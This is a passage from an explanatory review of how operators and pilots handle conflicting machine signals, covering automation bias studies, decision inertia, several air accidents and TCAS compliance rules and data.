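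Wiczorek and Meyer suggest instead that people treat an aid as a teammate. They feel they should take some of its advice because it is there to help, but also contribute something themselves. The study did not test this explanation directly, but it could account for both errors. Suppose the students and the aid err independently, and a student sides with the aid in half of all disagreements, whichever aid she has. She would be right about 86% of the time with the better aid and 76% with the worse one, and would seem to trust the better aid too little and the worse one too much. The real students did adjust to the quality of the aid, but not enough.

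Ignoring the worse aid may not have been the best strategy either. If its errors were independent of the student's, a recommendation that was right 70% of the time could still help when the student was almost undecided. The students' results fell because they gave the aid more weight than this would justify.

In the preregistered study *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants decided whether two images showed the same person, with help from a face recognition algorithm. The average participant improved with this help but remained less accurate than the algorithm alone. Participants with greater trust in the algorithm improved more, although exploratory analyses suggested that they also accepted more of its mistakes.

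### When pilots follow a machine that is wrong

Automation bias means following a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist prompted pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Other cockpit indicators contradicted the prompt, but 75% of the pilots followed it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

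Human factors researchers call this an error of commission, because the pilots acted on a wrong instruction. An error of omission occurs when an operator does nothing because the machine gave no alert, even though other instruments show a problem. For example, a pilot relying on the autopilot might fail to notice from the altimeter that the aircraft is drifting off its planned altitude.

Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish between weak automation bias, in which the operator doesn't check the contradictory evidence, and strong automation bias, in which she sees it but follows the machine anyway. Researchers can't tell which occurred from the number of wrong engine shutdowns alone. Making the evidence easier to see should help prevent the weak form but may do little to prevent the strong one.

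In both the robot experiment and weak automation bias, operators fail to look at evidence that would resolve the conflict, but the robot's operators persisted with their own plan instead of the machine's. Narrow attention probably leads operators to continue what they are already doing, whether the plan was theirs or the machine's.

### What decides which error appears?

None of these experiments varied visible evidence, workload, past false alarms and self-confidence together. Ranking these causes therefore means comparing studies with different tasks and participants, so any ranking is tentative.

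Visible evidence seems to strongly influence operators, but it can lead to better or worse decisions. In the parallel approaches, a vivid picture of the traffic gave pilots a basis for rejecting commands that were usually better than their own judgement. In the robot study, the four participants who looked at the battery display made the right decision. Whether a display shows the evidence that separates a correct output from a wrong one probably matters more than how much it shows. Jovchevski and colleagues report that, in work by Skitka and colleagues, participants' belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether they followed wrong advice when contradictory information was easy to find. When it was harder to find, their vigilance and effort mattered more.

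The evidence on workload is mixed. Pritchett and Hansman found no significant difference in how often pilots followed TCAS between hand-flown and autopilot approaches. Reviews list high workload and time pressure among the conditions that affect automation bias, but the bias also appears when people have only one task, such as reading an electrocardiogram with computer support. Automation bias therefore doesn't require a heavy workload, though a heavy workload probably leaves less time for the checks that would prevent it.

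Past false alarms have a clearer effect. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, student pilots using a traffic alert display complied less as the system gave more false alerts, but performed better on the flying task. This could be a sensible shift of attention, except when an alert is real. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer found that when the risk was high, people rechecked more often with a system prone to false alarms, even after it had indicated that nothing was wrong. False alarms therefore seem to make people doubt a system's all-clear indications as well as its alarms.

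People may also expect machines to be perfect and overreact when they are not. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) gives this as a possible reason why users often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids. It also cites earlier work suggesting that an aid may be worse than none once its reliability falls below about 70% to 75%. That range can't be universal, because an aid's value depends on how well people do without it. Real emergencies are so rare that pilots may see many false collision alarms and hardly any correct ones.

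Confidence in one's own skill is the least settled of the four. Pritchett and Hansman expected pilots to check commands more when they trusted themselves more than the system, and the face-matching study found that people who trusted themselves more than the algorithm gained less from it. But confidence predicted nothing in the quality-control task, and *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* cites newer research in which more self-confident people better matched their trust to the machine's abilities. Experience doesn't reliably protect people either. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, more experienced pilots were more likely to make errors of omission.

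No one seems to have directly replicated the parallel-approach or robot experiments in 2025 or 2026. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes research on automation bias in modern AI-supported work as limited. The laboratory findings also may not carry over to an AI adviser like the one in the chemical plant. The students with the better aid needed feedback after every decision to use it well, but the night operator may never find out whether the adviser was right about the sensor, especially if she shuts the plant down.

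## Why do operators hesitate, and when does a decision stall?

Participants in the laboratory studies usually had to give an answer, such as passing or rejecting a product. The night operator at the chemical plant can also put off answering. If her supervisor walked in after 90 seconds and found the process still running, that alone would not explain the delay. The operator might be:

- checking something that could still change her decision in time
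- working slowly through evidence that points both ways
- going over the same options without learning anything new, which is decision inertia
- adjusting one thing after another without settling on what is wrong.

### What happens during the delay

A check is useful if it could still change the decision in time. Phoning a technician who can read a separate gauge on the vessel might be useful, but checking the temperature again would not be, because the operator learned almost nothing from it the first time.

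Conflicting evidence slows down even an operator who weighs it well. Suppose she starts with even odds of a hazard and decides once the odds reach nine to one either way. Each reading takes ten seconds and shifts the odds by a factor of three. Two readings that agree move the odds to three to one and then nine to one, so she decides after 20 seconds. If the second reading contradicts the first, the odds return to even and she needs two more that agree, so she decides after 40 seconds at the earliest. If she has only 30 seconds, the conflict forces her to act on weaker evidence than she wanted.

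In decision inertia, the operator keeps deliberating but gains nothing by it. She pictures the harm of shutting down, then the harm of carrying on, then returns to the first. Suppose she expects 40 units of harm from shutting down and 42 from carrying on, and every 30 seconds of delay adds 5 to both. Choosing the worse option immediately would add only 2 units of harm, so she would do better to toss a coin at the start than to deliberate for 30 seconds. The choice feels hard because both options are terrible, but without new information, more thought can prevent only the difference in harm between them.

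An operator can also act repeatedly, and look decisive, without deciding what is wrong. She might slow the feed, switch to a backup pump and reset the controller, each time in response to the latest reading. None of these actions tests an explanation, and each changes the readings she needs to find the cause. If the pressure reading then falls, she can't tell which action worked or whether the sensor recovered.

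### Commanders who could not commit

Research on decision inertia comes mainly from police, fire and ambulance command. In the doctoral thesis *Cognition in crisis* (University of Liverpool), Power (2015) defines it as redundant deliberation over a choice "for no positive gain". Power developed the concept after noticing that critics of emergency responses complained less about poor decisions than about failures to act.

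In *Decision inertia*, Alison, Power and colleagues (2015) studied how emergency agencies handled a simulated sudden disaster, focusing on failures to act when a decision-maker struggles to choose between outcomes that seem equally bad. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, attributes such delays to anticipated regret, which makes people want to wait just when action matters most. It suggests setting clear strategic goals and, where a decision has no natural deadline, setting an artificial one. Both suggestions are plausible, but observing an exercise doesn't test them. Testing the effect of deadlines, for example, would require comparing teams that had one with similar teams that did not.

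For *Redundant Deliberation About Negative Consequences*, Power and Alison (2017) interviewed 31 British commanders (12 from the police, 15 from fire and rescue and four from ambulance services). They used the Critical Decision Method, in which an interviewer takes someone back through a difficult incident step by step. In an account of this research for the University of Liverpool, Power reports that indecisive commanders were thinking intensely about how to act rather than trying to avoid the choice, but the thinking did not help.

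Conflicting goals may be one cause of hesitation. A summary by CREST, a British research centre on security threats, describes "save life" and "reduce harm" as psychologically incompatible. Saving life directs a commander's attention to what they could achieve, while reducing harm directs it to what could go wrong. For example, sending a crew into a damaged building might save the people inside but kill some of the crew. *Decision inertia in critical incidents* (Power and Alison, 2019) describes decision-makers who go back and forth between assessing the situation and considering their options until the chance to act has gone.

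The interviews are good evidence that commanders recognise this experience, but much weaker evidence of how common it is. The commanders were recalling difficult incidents whose outcomes they already knew. It is also hard to show that deliberation was redundant, because a commander who thinks for ten minutes and finds nothing new may have had a reasonable chance of finding something when she started.

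The night operator's problem differs partly from a commander's because she doesn't know whether the pressure is real, whereas a commander may know the facts well and still dislike every option. The Department of Energy's rule that safety comes before production would spare her one of the commanders' loops because it ranks the two goals, but it would not help if the shutdown were itself dangerous.

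### Reaction times when trouble is expected

Surprise can add to the delay because an operator who expected a normal night first has to work out what kind of situation she is in. The reaction times in the parallel-approach experiments are weak evidence of how long this takes, because the participants had reason to expect trouble. Crews who don't expect it may well be slower. To measure the difference, researchers would need to give comparable pilots the same failure with and without warning.

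The robot experiment came closer to creating real surprise, but it had no comparison group that expected the battery failure, so it can't isolate the effect of surprise. A surprised operator may also react quickly but wrongly, and average reaction time doesn't measure whether the reaction was correct.

### Aeroperú 603: a second opinion from the same sensors

Aeroperú flight 603, a Boeing 757 with 70 people on board, left Lima for Santiago shortly after 00:41 on 2 October 1996. Maintenance workers had taped over its static ports, small openings used to measure outside air pressure, before polishing the fuselage, and nobody had removed the tape. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996), a letter from the American accident investigators, explains that altimeters use static pressure alone, while airspeed indicators compare it with the pressure in forward-facing tubes called pitot probes. Partly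 blocked static ports make both altitude and airspeed read too low in a climb and too high in a descent.

*Case Study AeroPerú 603*, a pilot's analysis by Albright, reproduces the cockpit transcript with times. At 00:42:12, the co-pilot said the altimeters were stuck. Warnings about the rudder and trim systems followed within about 80 seconds, probably because of the false airspeed. At 00:46:07, the co-pilot asked the controller whether they were at 4,000 feet, and the controller said they were. The speed indications fell to zero, then recovered after the crew switched to another source of air data. At 00:50:14, both pilots said they were OK.

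The trouble returned during the descent. The overspeed warning sounded at about 00:57, although the engines were idling and the captain had extended the speed brakes, panels that slow the aircraft. It started again about two minutes later and continued to the end of the recording. At 00:59:27, the stall warning sounded as well. An overspeed warning means the aircraft is flying too fast, and a stall warning means the wings are close to losing lift, usually because the aircraft is too slow. The co-pilot thought they were stalling, but at 01:00:22 the captain called the warning fictitious.

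The controller gave the crew the aircraft's ground speed and altitude. The ground speed came from radar tracking, which did not depend on the aircraft's air pressure sensors. But the altitude came from the aircraft's transponder, which took it from the same static system as the altimeters (Ladkin, 1996). The crew had sensibly stopped trusting their altimeters and asked an outside source, but the altitude they received contained the same error. This common-cause error made the check worthless as evidence, and the crew could not tell that from the controller's answer.

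The crew could have used the ground speed to work out that the overspeed warning was false. Shortly after 01:03, the captain's indicator showed about 370 knots while the controller reported a ground speed of 220. For both to be right, the aircraft would have needed a headwind of at least 150 knots, and more in practice, because at 10,000 feet an aircraft moves through the air faster than its indicator shows. The wind at take-off had been calm. However, the crew would have had to do this arithmetic with several alarms sounding.

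The crew had other independent signals too. According to Albright, the stall warning used vanes that measure airflow angle, so the tape did not affect it. *B752, en-route, vicinity Chancay Peru, 1996*, an online accident summary, lists the stall and ground proximity warnings as working correctly. It also faults the crew for not using their radio altimeters, which measure height by radio echo. The artificial horizons also worked, as the co-pilot noticed at 01:06:48. With these, the crew could have set a known nose angle and engine power, which produce a roughly predictable speed, without an airspeed indicator.

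The ground proximity warning "too low, terrain" first sounded at 01:02:44. Within half a minute, the co-pilot asked the controller how this could be when they were supposed to be at 10,000 feet. The controller's display also showed 10,000 feet. The warning returned at 01:10:17 and did not stop. One second after it returned, the controller read out another altitude, 9,700 feet. The aircraft struck the sea at 01:10:57. According to the NTSB, the captain's instruments still showed about 9,500 feet at impact.

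The crew had almost 29 minutes from the first sign of trouble, and eight from the first terrain warning. They ran checklists, changed data sources, tried to engage the autopilot and asked for another aircraft to guide them, but they kept changing their minds about what was wrong. At 00:57:42, the captain suspected the instruments' data source, yet at 01:10:06 he was asking how they could be flying so fast with the power off. They kept acting without settling on an explanation, and ended up relying on a false altitude.

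Knowing which warnings used which sensors would have helped the pilots of flight 603 most. Another Boeing 757 had crashed in February 1996 after a blocked pitot probe caused similarly confusing warnings. Albright lists the independence of the stall warning among the lessons of that crash. Investigators published their report on the February crash on 25 October, three weeks after flight 603 crashed.

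### Air France 447: a warning that stopped at the wrong time

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain was out of the cockpit and two co-pilots were at the controls, according to AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). At 2:10:05 UTC, the autopilot disconnected because ice crystals had blocked the pitot probes and the measured airspeeds no longer agreed.

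According to the *Final Report* (2012) from BEA, the French accident investigators, the crew's control inputs then destabilised the flight path, and the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed information with the procedure for it. The pilot flying kept making nose-up inputs, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*.

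The captain returned at about 2:11:40, and the stall warning stopped a few seconds later, although the aircraft was still stalled. The warning depended on the measured angle of the airflow, which the aircraft's systems treated as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots. The captain had therefore heard only a few seconds of the warning, which was the clearest evidence of what was wrong.

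Below 60 knots, the warning would be silent whether or not the aircraft was stalled, so its silence was no evidence of safety (a likelihood ratio of 1). Its return was more misleading. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, which is how a pilot recovers from a stall, the measured speed rose, the airflow angle became valid again and the warning resumed. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall. The timing doesn't prove that this pilot reasoned that way, but it shows how he could have drawn the wrong conclusion from a warning that was working correctly.

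The whole descent from cruise to the sea took no more than four and a half minutes, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organisation. When the stall warning first stopped, a little under three minutes remained, and the crew could still have recovered for only part of that time. They had some good evidence before then. The warning had sounded for almost a minute, and the speeds on the left-hand display and the standby instrument agreed again after a little less than a minute of inconsistency. The altimeters were useful too, since the aircraft fell from its highest point at an average of more than 10,000 feet a minute.

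The pilots kept acting, so decision inertia is a poor description. The continued nose-up inputs look more like perseveration, though it is unclear whether the pilot flying had a plan to persevere with. The crew seem to have had no working explanation of what was happening, rather than being stuck between two. The intermittent stall warning made an explanation harder to find.

### West Air Sweden 294: a disagreement removed from view

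In the third accident, the pilot responded almost immediately. Two pilots were flying mail from Oslo to Tromsø on 8 January 2016 in a Bombardier CRJ200. The night was moonless and they could see no horizon outside, so they depended entirely on three independent attitude indicators, which show whether the aircraft is climbing, descending or banking. One was in front of each pilot and the third was a standby. SHK's *Final report RL 2016:11e* (2016), from the Swedish accident investigation authority, gives the sequence from 00:19:20, when the unit supplying the captain's display failed:

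| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The captain's display began to show the nose rising, though the aircraft was flying level |
| 2 | The captain exclaimed, and the autopilot disconnected immediately afterwards |
| 3 | A caution chime sounded and the elevators moved to push the nose down |
| 5 | The captain's display passed 30 degrees nose-up and removed any message about a disagreement |
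| 13 | Red arrows on the two pilots' displays pointed in opposite directions, with no message about a disagreement |
| 17 | The aircraft exceeded its maximum operating speed |
| 30 | The co-pilot made a distress call |
| 80 | The aircraft hit the ground upside down |

The crew needed the disagreement message, a yellow box that appears on each display when the two displays differ by more than 4 degrees for 0.7 seconds. The false nose angle grew by about 6 degrees a second, so the box should have appeared between one and two seconds into the event. But when a display shows an extreme attitude, it removes secondary information to help the pilot concentrate on recovery, and in this design that included the disagreement message. The box is meant to flash for its first five seconds, but it would have disappeared from the captain's display in less than four.

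The captain also had evidence against the false reading. Two seconds into the event, the recorded pitch was about 15 degrees nose-up, but speed and altitude had not changed. The other two attitude indicators did not depend on the failed unit. If the captain had compared all three, he would probably have found that the other two agreed with each other and not with his. He could then have used a switch between the seats to feed the co-pilot's attitude information to both displays.

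SHK concludes that the captain was surprised and lost spatial orientation. He still reacted quickly, and the elevators moved about a second after his exclamation. He followed the wrong signal before he had a realistic chance to recognise the error. In hindsight, a few more seconds of level flight would have done little harm. But waiting would have been dangerous if the aircraft really had been pitching up at 6 degrees a second, and he saw nothing on the display in front of him to make him doubt that it was.

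His response made the conflict harder to resolve. The dive briefly produced negative g-forces, which lift people and loose objects, and SHK thinks these probably impaired the pilots' ability to respond rationally. When the aircraft actually entered an extreme attitude, the co-pilot's display began to show red arrows too. The co-pilot said "turn right" about 12 seconds into the event and "turn left" three times starting at about 20 seconds. After that, the pilots talked mostly about which way to turn.

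Both pilots had practised the procedure for disagreeing displays, but in a simulator that kept the message on the screen. SHK also found that at first they were not communicating effectively with each other. If each had said aloud what his own display showed, the disagreement would have been clear even without the message. SHK recommended standard calls for unexpected situations and displays that keep relevant cautions visible in extreme attitudes. The crew effectively had less than the full 80 seconds, because their best opportunity to resolve the conflict had probably passed within the first 13.

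### Why accident reports can't give frequencies

Accident investigators start from a crash and work backwards, so they rarely write as much about crews who faced the same conflict and landed safely. Suppose that 1,000 crews lose their airspeed readings, 50 of them raise the nose too far, and one of those 50 crashes. The crash report alone could not show that 5% of crews made that error and 98% of those survived, so a reader might conclude that the error is usually fatal.

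Estimating these shares requires records of flights that ended well. Some evidence of this kind existed for Air France 447. AVweb quotes the BEA's finding that EASA had analysed pitot icing events and confirmed how serious the failure was, but had decided against making new probes mandatory. Records of such events could show how often other crews lost their airspeed readings and how they responded, but they would be incomplete if crews did not report brief failures.

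Recordings also capture some kinds of delay better than others. They preserve speech and control movements, so an investigator can see a pilot change data sources or push the nose down. But a pilot silently going over the same two options looks much like one reading the instruments. The absence of clear decision inertia in these three crews is therefore weak evidence that it is rare in cockpits.

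Knowing the outcome can also make a crew's mistakes look more obvious than they were. Albright writes that the Aeroperú pilots refused to believe the terrain warning. According to the transcript, the co-pilot reported it to the controller within 15 seconds and soon asked how it fitted with an altitude of 10,000 feet. He took the warning seriously enough to check it, but got a false answer from a source he had reason to trust. "Refused" therefore seems too strong, even though climbing at once would have been safer.

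Official causes also depend on where investigators choose to look. The BEA puts the pilots' control inputs near the start of its causal sequence. SHK investigated a crew who also made a destabilising input within seconds, but it attributes that accident to "insufficient operational prerequisites" for managing a failure in a redundant system. Someone counting causes across reports might record one accident as pilot error and the other as an organisational failure, although the first seconds in the two cockpits had much in common.

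## Does a fixed rule about which signal wins solve the problem?

The crews in these three accidents had to work out for themselves which instrument to believe. Regulators have tried to settle one kind of conflict in advance with a fixed rule. If the collision avoidance system TCAS issues an instruction to climb and an air traffic controller tells the crew to descend, the rule is to climb. Regulators clarified this after a near miss and a collision in which crews had obeyed the controller instead. Researchers have since used surveys and radar recordings to measure how far pilots comply, but the results depend a good deal on how they count compliance.

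### How two aircraft agree on who climbs

The TCAS unit on each aircraft queries the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second and uses the replies to estimate how soon each will reach its closest point. If too little time is left, the unit issues a resolution advisory. When both aircraft have TCAS, the first unit to select a direction sends a message that rules out that direction for the other unit, so that the two crews aren't sent the same way. The other unit then selects the opposite direction. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher transponder address switches. The pilots take no part in this exchange, and the controller often learns of an advisory only when a crew reports it.

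Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude, 20 seconds from passing each other. TCAS tells the first crew to descend and the second to climb, each at the usual 1,500 feet a minute. Ignoring reaction times, each manoeuvre adds 500 feet of vertical separation by the time they pass.

| First crew | Second crew | Vertical gap when they pass |
|---|---|---|
| Descends as told | Climbs as told | 1,000 feet |
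| Descends as told | Climbs at half the rate | 750 feet |
| Descends as told | Stays level | 500 feet |
| Descends as told | Descends at the same rate | None |

The first crew responds correctly in every row. In the last row, the second crew cancels the whole benefit, so the aircraft are as close as if neither crew had acted.

Whether a crew should obey their advisory therefore depends partly on what they expect the other crew to do. If they have no other information, they should go against it only if they think the other crew are more likely to go against their own advisory than to follow it.

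### Four crews descend

On 31 January 2001, Japan Airlines flight 907, a Boeing 747 with 427 people on board, was climbing towards 39,000 feet after leaving Tokyo. Flight 958, a DC-10 with 250 on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way to Tokyo. A trainee controller meant to tell flight 958 to descend but told flight 907 instead. TCAS worked correctly on both aircraft, instructing flight 907 to climb and flight 958 to descend. Flight 907's crew followed the controller and flight 958's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

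The trainee noticed that flight 958 was still level and told it to turn right, but the message did not get through. His supervisor then ordered flight 957 to climb, but no flight with that number was in the air. She presumably meant 907. The 747's pilots avoided the DC-10 only once they could see it, and the two aircraft passed about 135 metres apart. The manoeuvre injured 100 people on the 747.

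Seventeen months later, on the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev with 69 people on board and a DHL Boeing 757 with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zürich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Because of maintenance, he had only a fallback radar system and no working telephone lines to other controllers. Without his knowledge, technicians had also switched off a warning system that would have alerted him about two minutes before the collision.

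The conflict began at 23:34:49, 43 seconds before the collision. Within seconds of each other, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend and their TCAS issued an advisory to climb. They followed the controller and descended. The DHL crew also descended, following their own TCAS advisory. The controller knew of neither advisory. He repeated his instruction and told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. The DHL crew could not immediately tell him that they were descending, because he was busy with the Tupolev. The Tupolev's crew saw the DHL 757 about eight seconds before impact and tried to climb in the last two seconds. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, including 52 children.

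| Aircraft | TCAS | Controller | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Airlines 907 | Climb | Descend (meant for 958) | Descended |
| Japan Airlines 958 | Descend | Turn right (not received) | Descended |
| Bashkirian Tupolev | Climb | Descend | Descended |
| DHL 757 | Descend | No avoidance instruction | Descended |

TCAS deserved precedence even if controllers were otherwise better informed about the traffic. In each case, the TCAS units on the two aircraft had already coordinated their instructions, and the controller didn't know which way TCAS was directing the other aircraft. Two of these crews understandably believed the controller, who had a radar screen and whose job was to keep aircraft apart.

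The rules of the time did not clearly say that TCAS advisories take precedence over controllers' instructions. German investigators named ambiguous procedures for using TCAS as a cause of the Überlingen collision, along with shortcomings in Swiss air traffic control. In July 2002, the month of the collision, Japanese investigators published a request for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, to make clear that TCAS advisories always take precedence.

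### The duty since 2003

ICAO amended its rules in November 2003. *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a study by EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, describes what they require. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory (RA) immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre against it. They have five seconds to respond to the first advisory and 2.5 seconds for any that follow. The duty applies in all weather and all classes of airspace, even if the crew believe they can see the other aircraft. Only a few warnings, such as those for a stall or nearby ground, take priority over it.

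IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM* directly addresses the conflict at Überlingen. Under this guidance, the crew should follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and should tell the controller at once if it takes them away from their clearance. A controller who knows about an advisory should stop directing that aircraft until the traffic conflict is over, so telling the controller also removes the competing signal. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss regulator FOCA, likewise obliges pilots to obey an advisory immediately, even when it contradicts air traffic control.

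American practice gives pilots more discretion. Crews may decline an advisory if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and can stay clear. This exception covers the reason pilots worldwide most often give for disobeying an advisory.

### How often pilots comply

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar recordings from the busy airspace of western and central Europe. It measured compliance with 1,176 first advisories, each lasting at least eight seconds, in two ways. The standard method tests whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed, while the adjusted method tests whether it has changed its vertical speed as much as a prompt crew could have managed by that point.

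For example, suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet a minute when TCAS tells its crew to climb. Eight seconds later, after five seconds to react and three of normal acceleration, the aircraft would be climbing at about 450 feet a minute. The standard method requires 1,200 feet a minute at that point, so a correct response would fail. The adjusted method requires only about 150. By 12 seconds after the instruction, both methods require 1,200.

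*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, sets the results side by side:

| Response | Standard method, 8 seconds | Standard method, 12 seconds | Adjusted method, 8 seconds | Adjusted method, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |

The two methods nearly agree on correct responses after 12 seconds but differ greatly on opposite ones. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that the standard method counts too many responses as opposite. An aircraft that was descending fast may still be descending after eight seconds even though its pilot is pulling up as hard as TCAS requires. They say that deciding which method is better would require data recorded on board, which airlines do not generally release.

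Pilots complied less well with the plain climb and descend advisories that all four types of crew received in 2001 and 2002, following no more than 33% of them correctly by either method. By the adjusted method, around 40% of responses were in the right direction but too weak, and around 5% were in the opposite direction. Pilots also mishandled more than half of the later advisories that reversed or strengthened an earlier one. Airline crews generally did better than cargo, military and business crews.

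Most of the responses not counted as correct were pilots following the advisory too weakly, so these figures are less damaging to the rule than they look. Under the adjusted method, 55% of responses across all advisories were correct after eight seconds and 31% were weak. In the remaining 14% or so, pilots did nothing, overdid the manoeuvre or went the wrong way. A weak climb gives less separation than a full one, as in the second row of the invented example, but it doesn't cancel the other crew's descent.

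The damage from disobeying an advisory also depends on whether the other crew have one. In 84% of the 1,084 encounters, only one aircraft received an advisory. Überlingen was one of the less common cases in which both crews receive one, and one crew's disobedience can cancel the benefit of the other's obedience.

The processed radar data update only every four seconds, so Michalski and Drozdowski could not determine exactly when an advisory started. They found that correct responses increased the vertical distance between aircraft, but wrong responses that badly reduced it were too rare for statistically significant conclusions. They did not study why pilots failed to comply.

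### Why pilots disobey

EUROCONTROL's 2017 study includes an online survey of 3,800 pilots, 1,387 of whom had received at least one advisory in the previous five years. EUROCONTROL estimates from their answers that pilots did not follow about 11% of advisories. That is close to the 14% left over in the radar data, perhaps because pilots who climb too slowly don't remember it as a failure to climb. The figure in the 1993 survey that Pritchett and Hansman cited was 24.7%. The clearer rule may have contributed to the drop, but TCAS has also changed since then and the two surveys asked different questions.

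The survey received 131 answers about why pilots had not followed an advisory:

| Reason | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Saw or avoided the other aircraft visually | 45% |
| The advisory ended before they could respond | 15% |
| Too close to the ground | 11% |
| Did not trust TCAS | 5% |
| Parallel approaches or closely spaced runways | 5% |
| A controller's instruction contradicted it | 4% |

The conflict that the rule addresses now accounts for only about one answer in 25. This is encouraging, but there is no earlier figure to compare it with because nobody asked the same question before 2003. Crews still followed a controller against an advisory in three of the seven incidents that EUROCONTROL describes in detail. EUROCONTROL chose those incidents as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

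Most of the remaining disobedience comes from pilots trusting their own eyes. In one of the seven incidents, a business jet was approaching to land when TCAS issued a climb advisory because of a small Cessna ahead. The crew had seen the Cessna and kept descending, not realising that it was descending too. After 13 seconds, TCAS reversed the advisory to a descent. The two aircraft passed at the same altitude, about 0.2 nautical miles apart. If the jet had climbed when first advised to, the vertical distance between them would have been more than 250 feet.

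The jet's crew could see the Cessna, which gave them information that TCAS lacked, but they overestimated how much they could learn from it. It's hard to judge from a distance whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, or even whether it is the one that triggered the advisory. But EUROCONTROL accepts that pilots may have had legitimate reasons, such as nearby terrain or too little time to react, in about 38% of the cases where they didn't follow an advisory, so measured compliance of 100% would not be a sensible aim.

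Training seems to matter, although the survey evidence is only a correlation. Among pilots who had not followed an advisory, 58% said their simulator instructors warned them before a TCAS exercise, compared with 46% of pilots who had followed one. Unannounced exercises may prepare pilots better for the surprise of a real advisory, but airlines that run them may also train their crews better in other ways. No pilot reported training for an advisory that reverses direction, which may help explain why so many handled later advisories badly.

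### Making the rule survive disobedience

Some pilots disobeyed because they misunderstood the advisory. An older version of TCAS often told crews to "adjust vertical speed", which meant that they should climb or descend more slowly, but some climbed or descended faster. This was the most common kind of advisory, up to two-thirds of the total, so a rule that pilots must obey could not work reliably unless the wording was clear. In version 7.1, designers replaced the phrase with "level off, level off", which names the manoeuvre. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists this version and the newer ACAS Xa/Xo as the only airborne collision avoidance systems now mandated in Europe.

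Version 7.1 also deals better with a crew that flies against its advisory. The previous version could fail to reverse its advisories when two aircraft were climbing or descending together within 100 feet of each other. Version 7.1 detects that one aircraft isn't responding correctly, reverses the advisory for the complying crew, and changes the other crew's advisory to match what they are already doing.

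TCAS can reverse an advisory only during a limited period. It waits at least ten seconds after the first advisory, to give the crew a chance to obey, and does not reverse in the last four seconds before the closest point, when a correct response is unlikely. If the first advisory comes 25 seconds before the closest point, TCAS can reverse it during 11 of those seconds. If it comes 14 seconds or less before, TCAS effectively cannot reverse it. The crew that obeyed the first advisory must also respond to the new one within 2.5 seconds, and the radar study suggests that crews often handle these changes badly.

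Another approach is to have the autopilot follow the advisory. EUROCONTROL describes an Airbus function that does this if the autopilot is engaged, and otherwise shows the pilot how to fly the manoeuvre. The automatic manoeuvre starts without delay and is equivalent to the pilot response that TCAS is designed around, so it should address the weak responses. This is the only measure EUROCONTROL identified that could limit the harm from pilots not following advisories correctly. EUROCONTROL doesn't compare outcomes with and without the function, so its account makes the benefit plausible but doesn't prove it. The autopilot can't help if the pilot disconnects it to follow what he sees out of the window.

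Airbus has also developed a function that slows an aircraft's climb or descent as it approaches its assigned level, so that TCAS doesn't issue an unnecessary advisory. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, should reduce unnecessary advisories too. Katz (2025) counts both TCAS and ACAS X among the solutions regulators have accepted. Fewer unnecessary advisories would disrupt fewer flights and give pilots less reason to doubt the advisories they still receive.

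Pilots can also avoid the rule by turning the signal off. Michalski and Drozdowski note that crews sometimes switch TCAS to a mode without resolution advisories during parallel approaches, where they expect unwanted ones. After excluding low altitudes and short periods, the researchers found this mode in use on 0.6% of flights over 14 days, though they believe crews selected it by mistake on most of those flights. Another 1.4% flew with TCAS out of service or switched off, bringing the total without resolution advisories to about one flight in 50.

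### Terrain warnings from a false position

A fixed precedence rule works only if the signal it favours is reliable, and interference from outside the aircraft can make that signal unreliable. Jamming drowns out satellite-navigation signals, and spoofing imitates them with false ones. An enhanced terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground. If spoofing makes the aircraft appear to be among mountains when it is cruising far above them, the system may issue a "pull up" warning. Airlines train crews to obey this warning at once, because a crew that stops to check a real one may hit the mountain.

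The rule can still be right when false warnings are frequent. Suppose that missing a real warning does 1,000 units of harm, a needless climb does 1, and spoofing is so common in some area that only one warning in 200 is real. Obeying every warning still does less harm on average than ignoring them all. That would change if a needless climb did more than about 5 units of harm, as it might near other traffic or close to the highest altitude the aircraft can sustain.

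Habit is probably a bigger threat. After several false warnings, a crew may stop believing the system, just as the student pilots in the earlier laboratory study complied less with a traffic display that gave more false alerts. The crew may then still disbelieve the system in an area without interference, where the next warning could be real.

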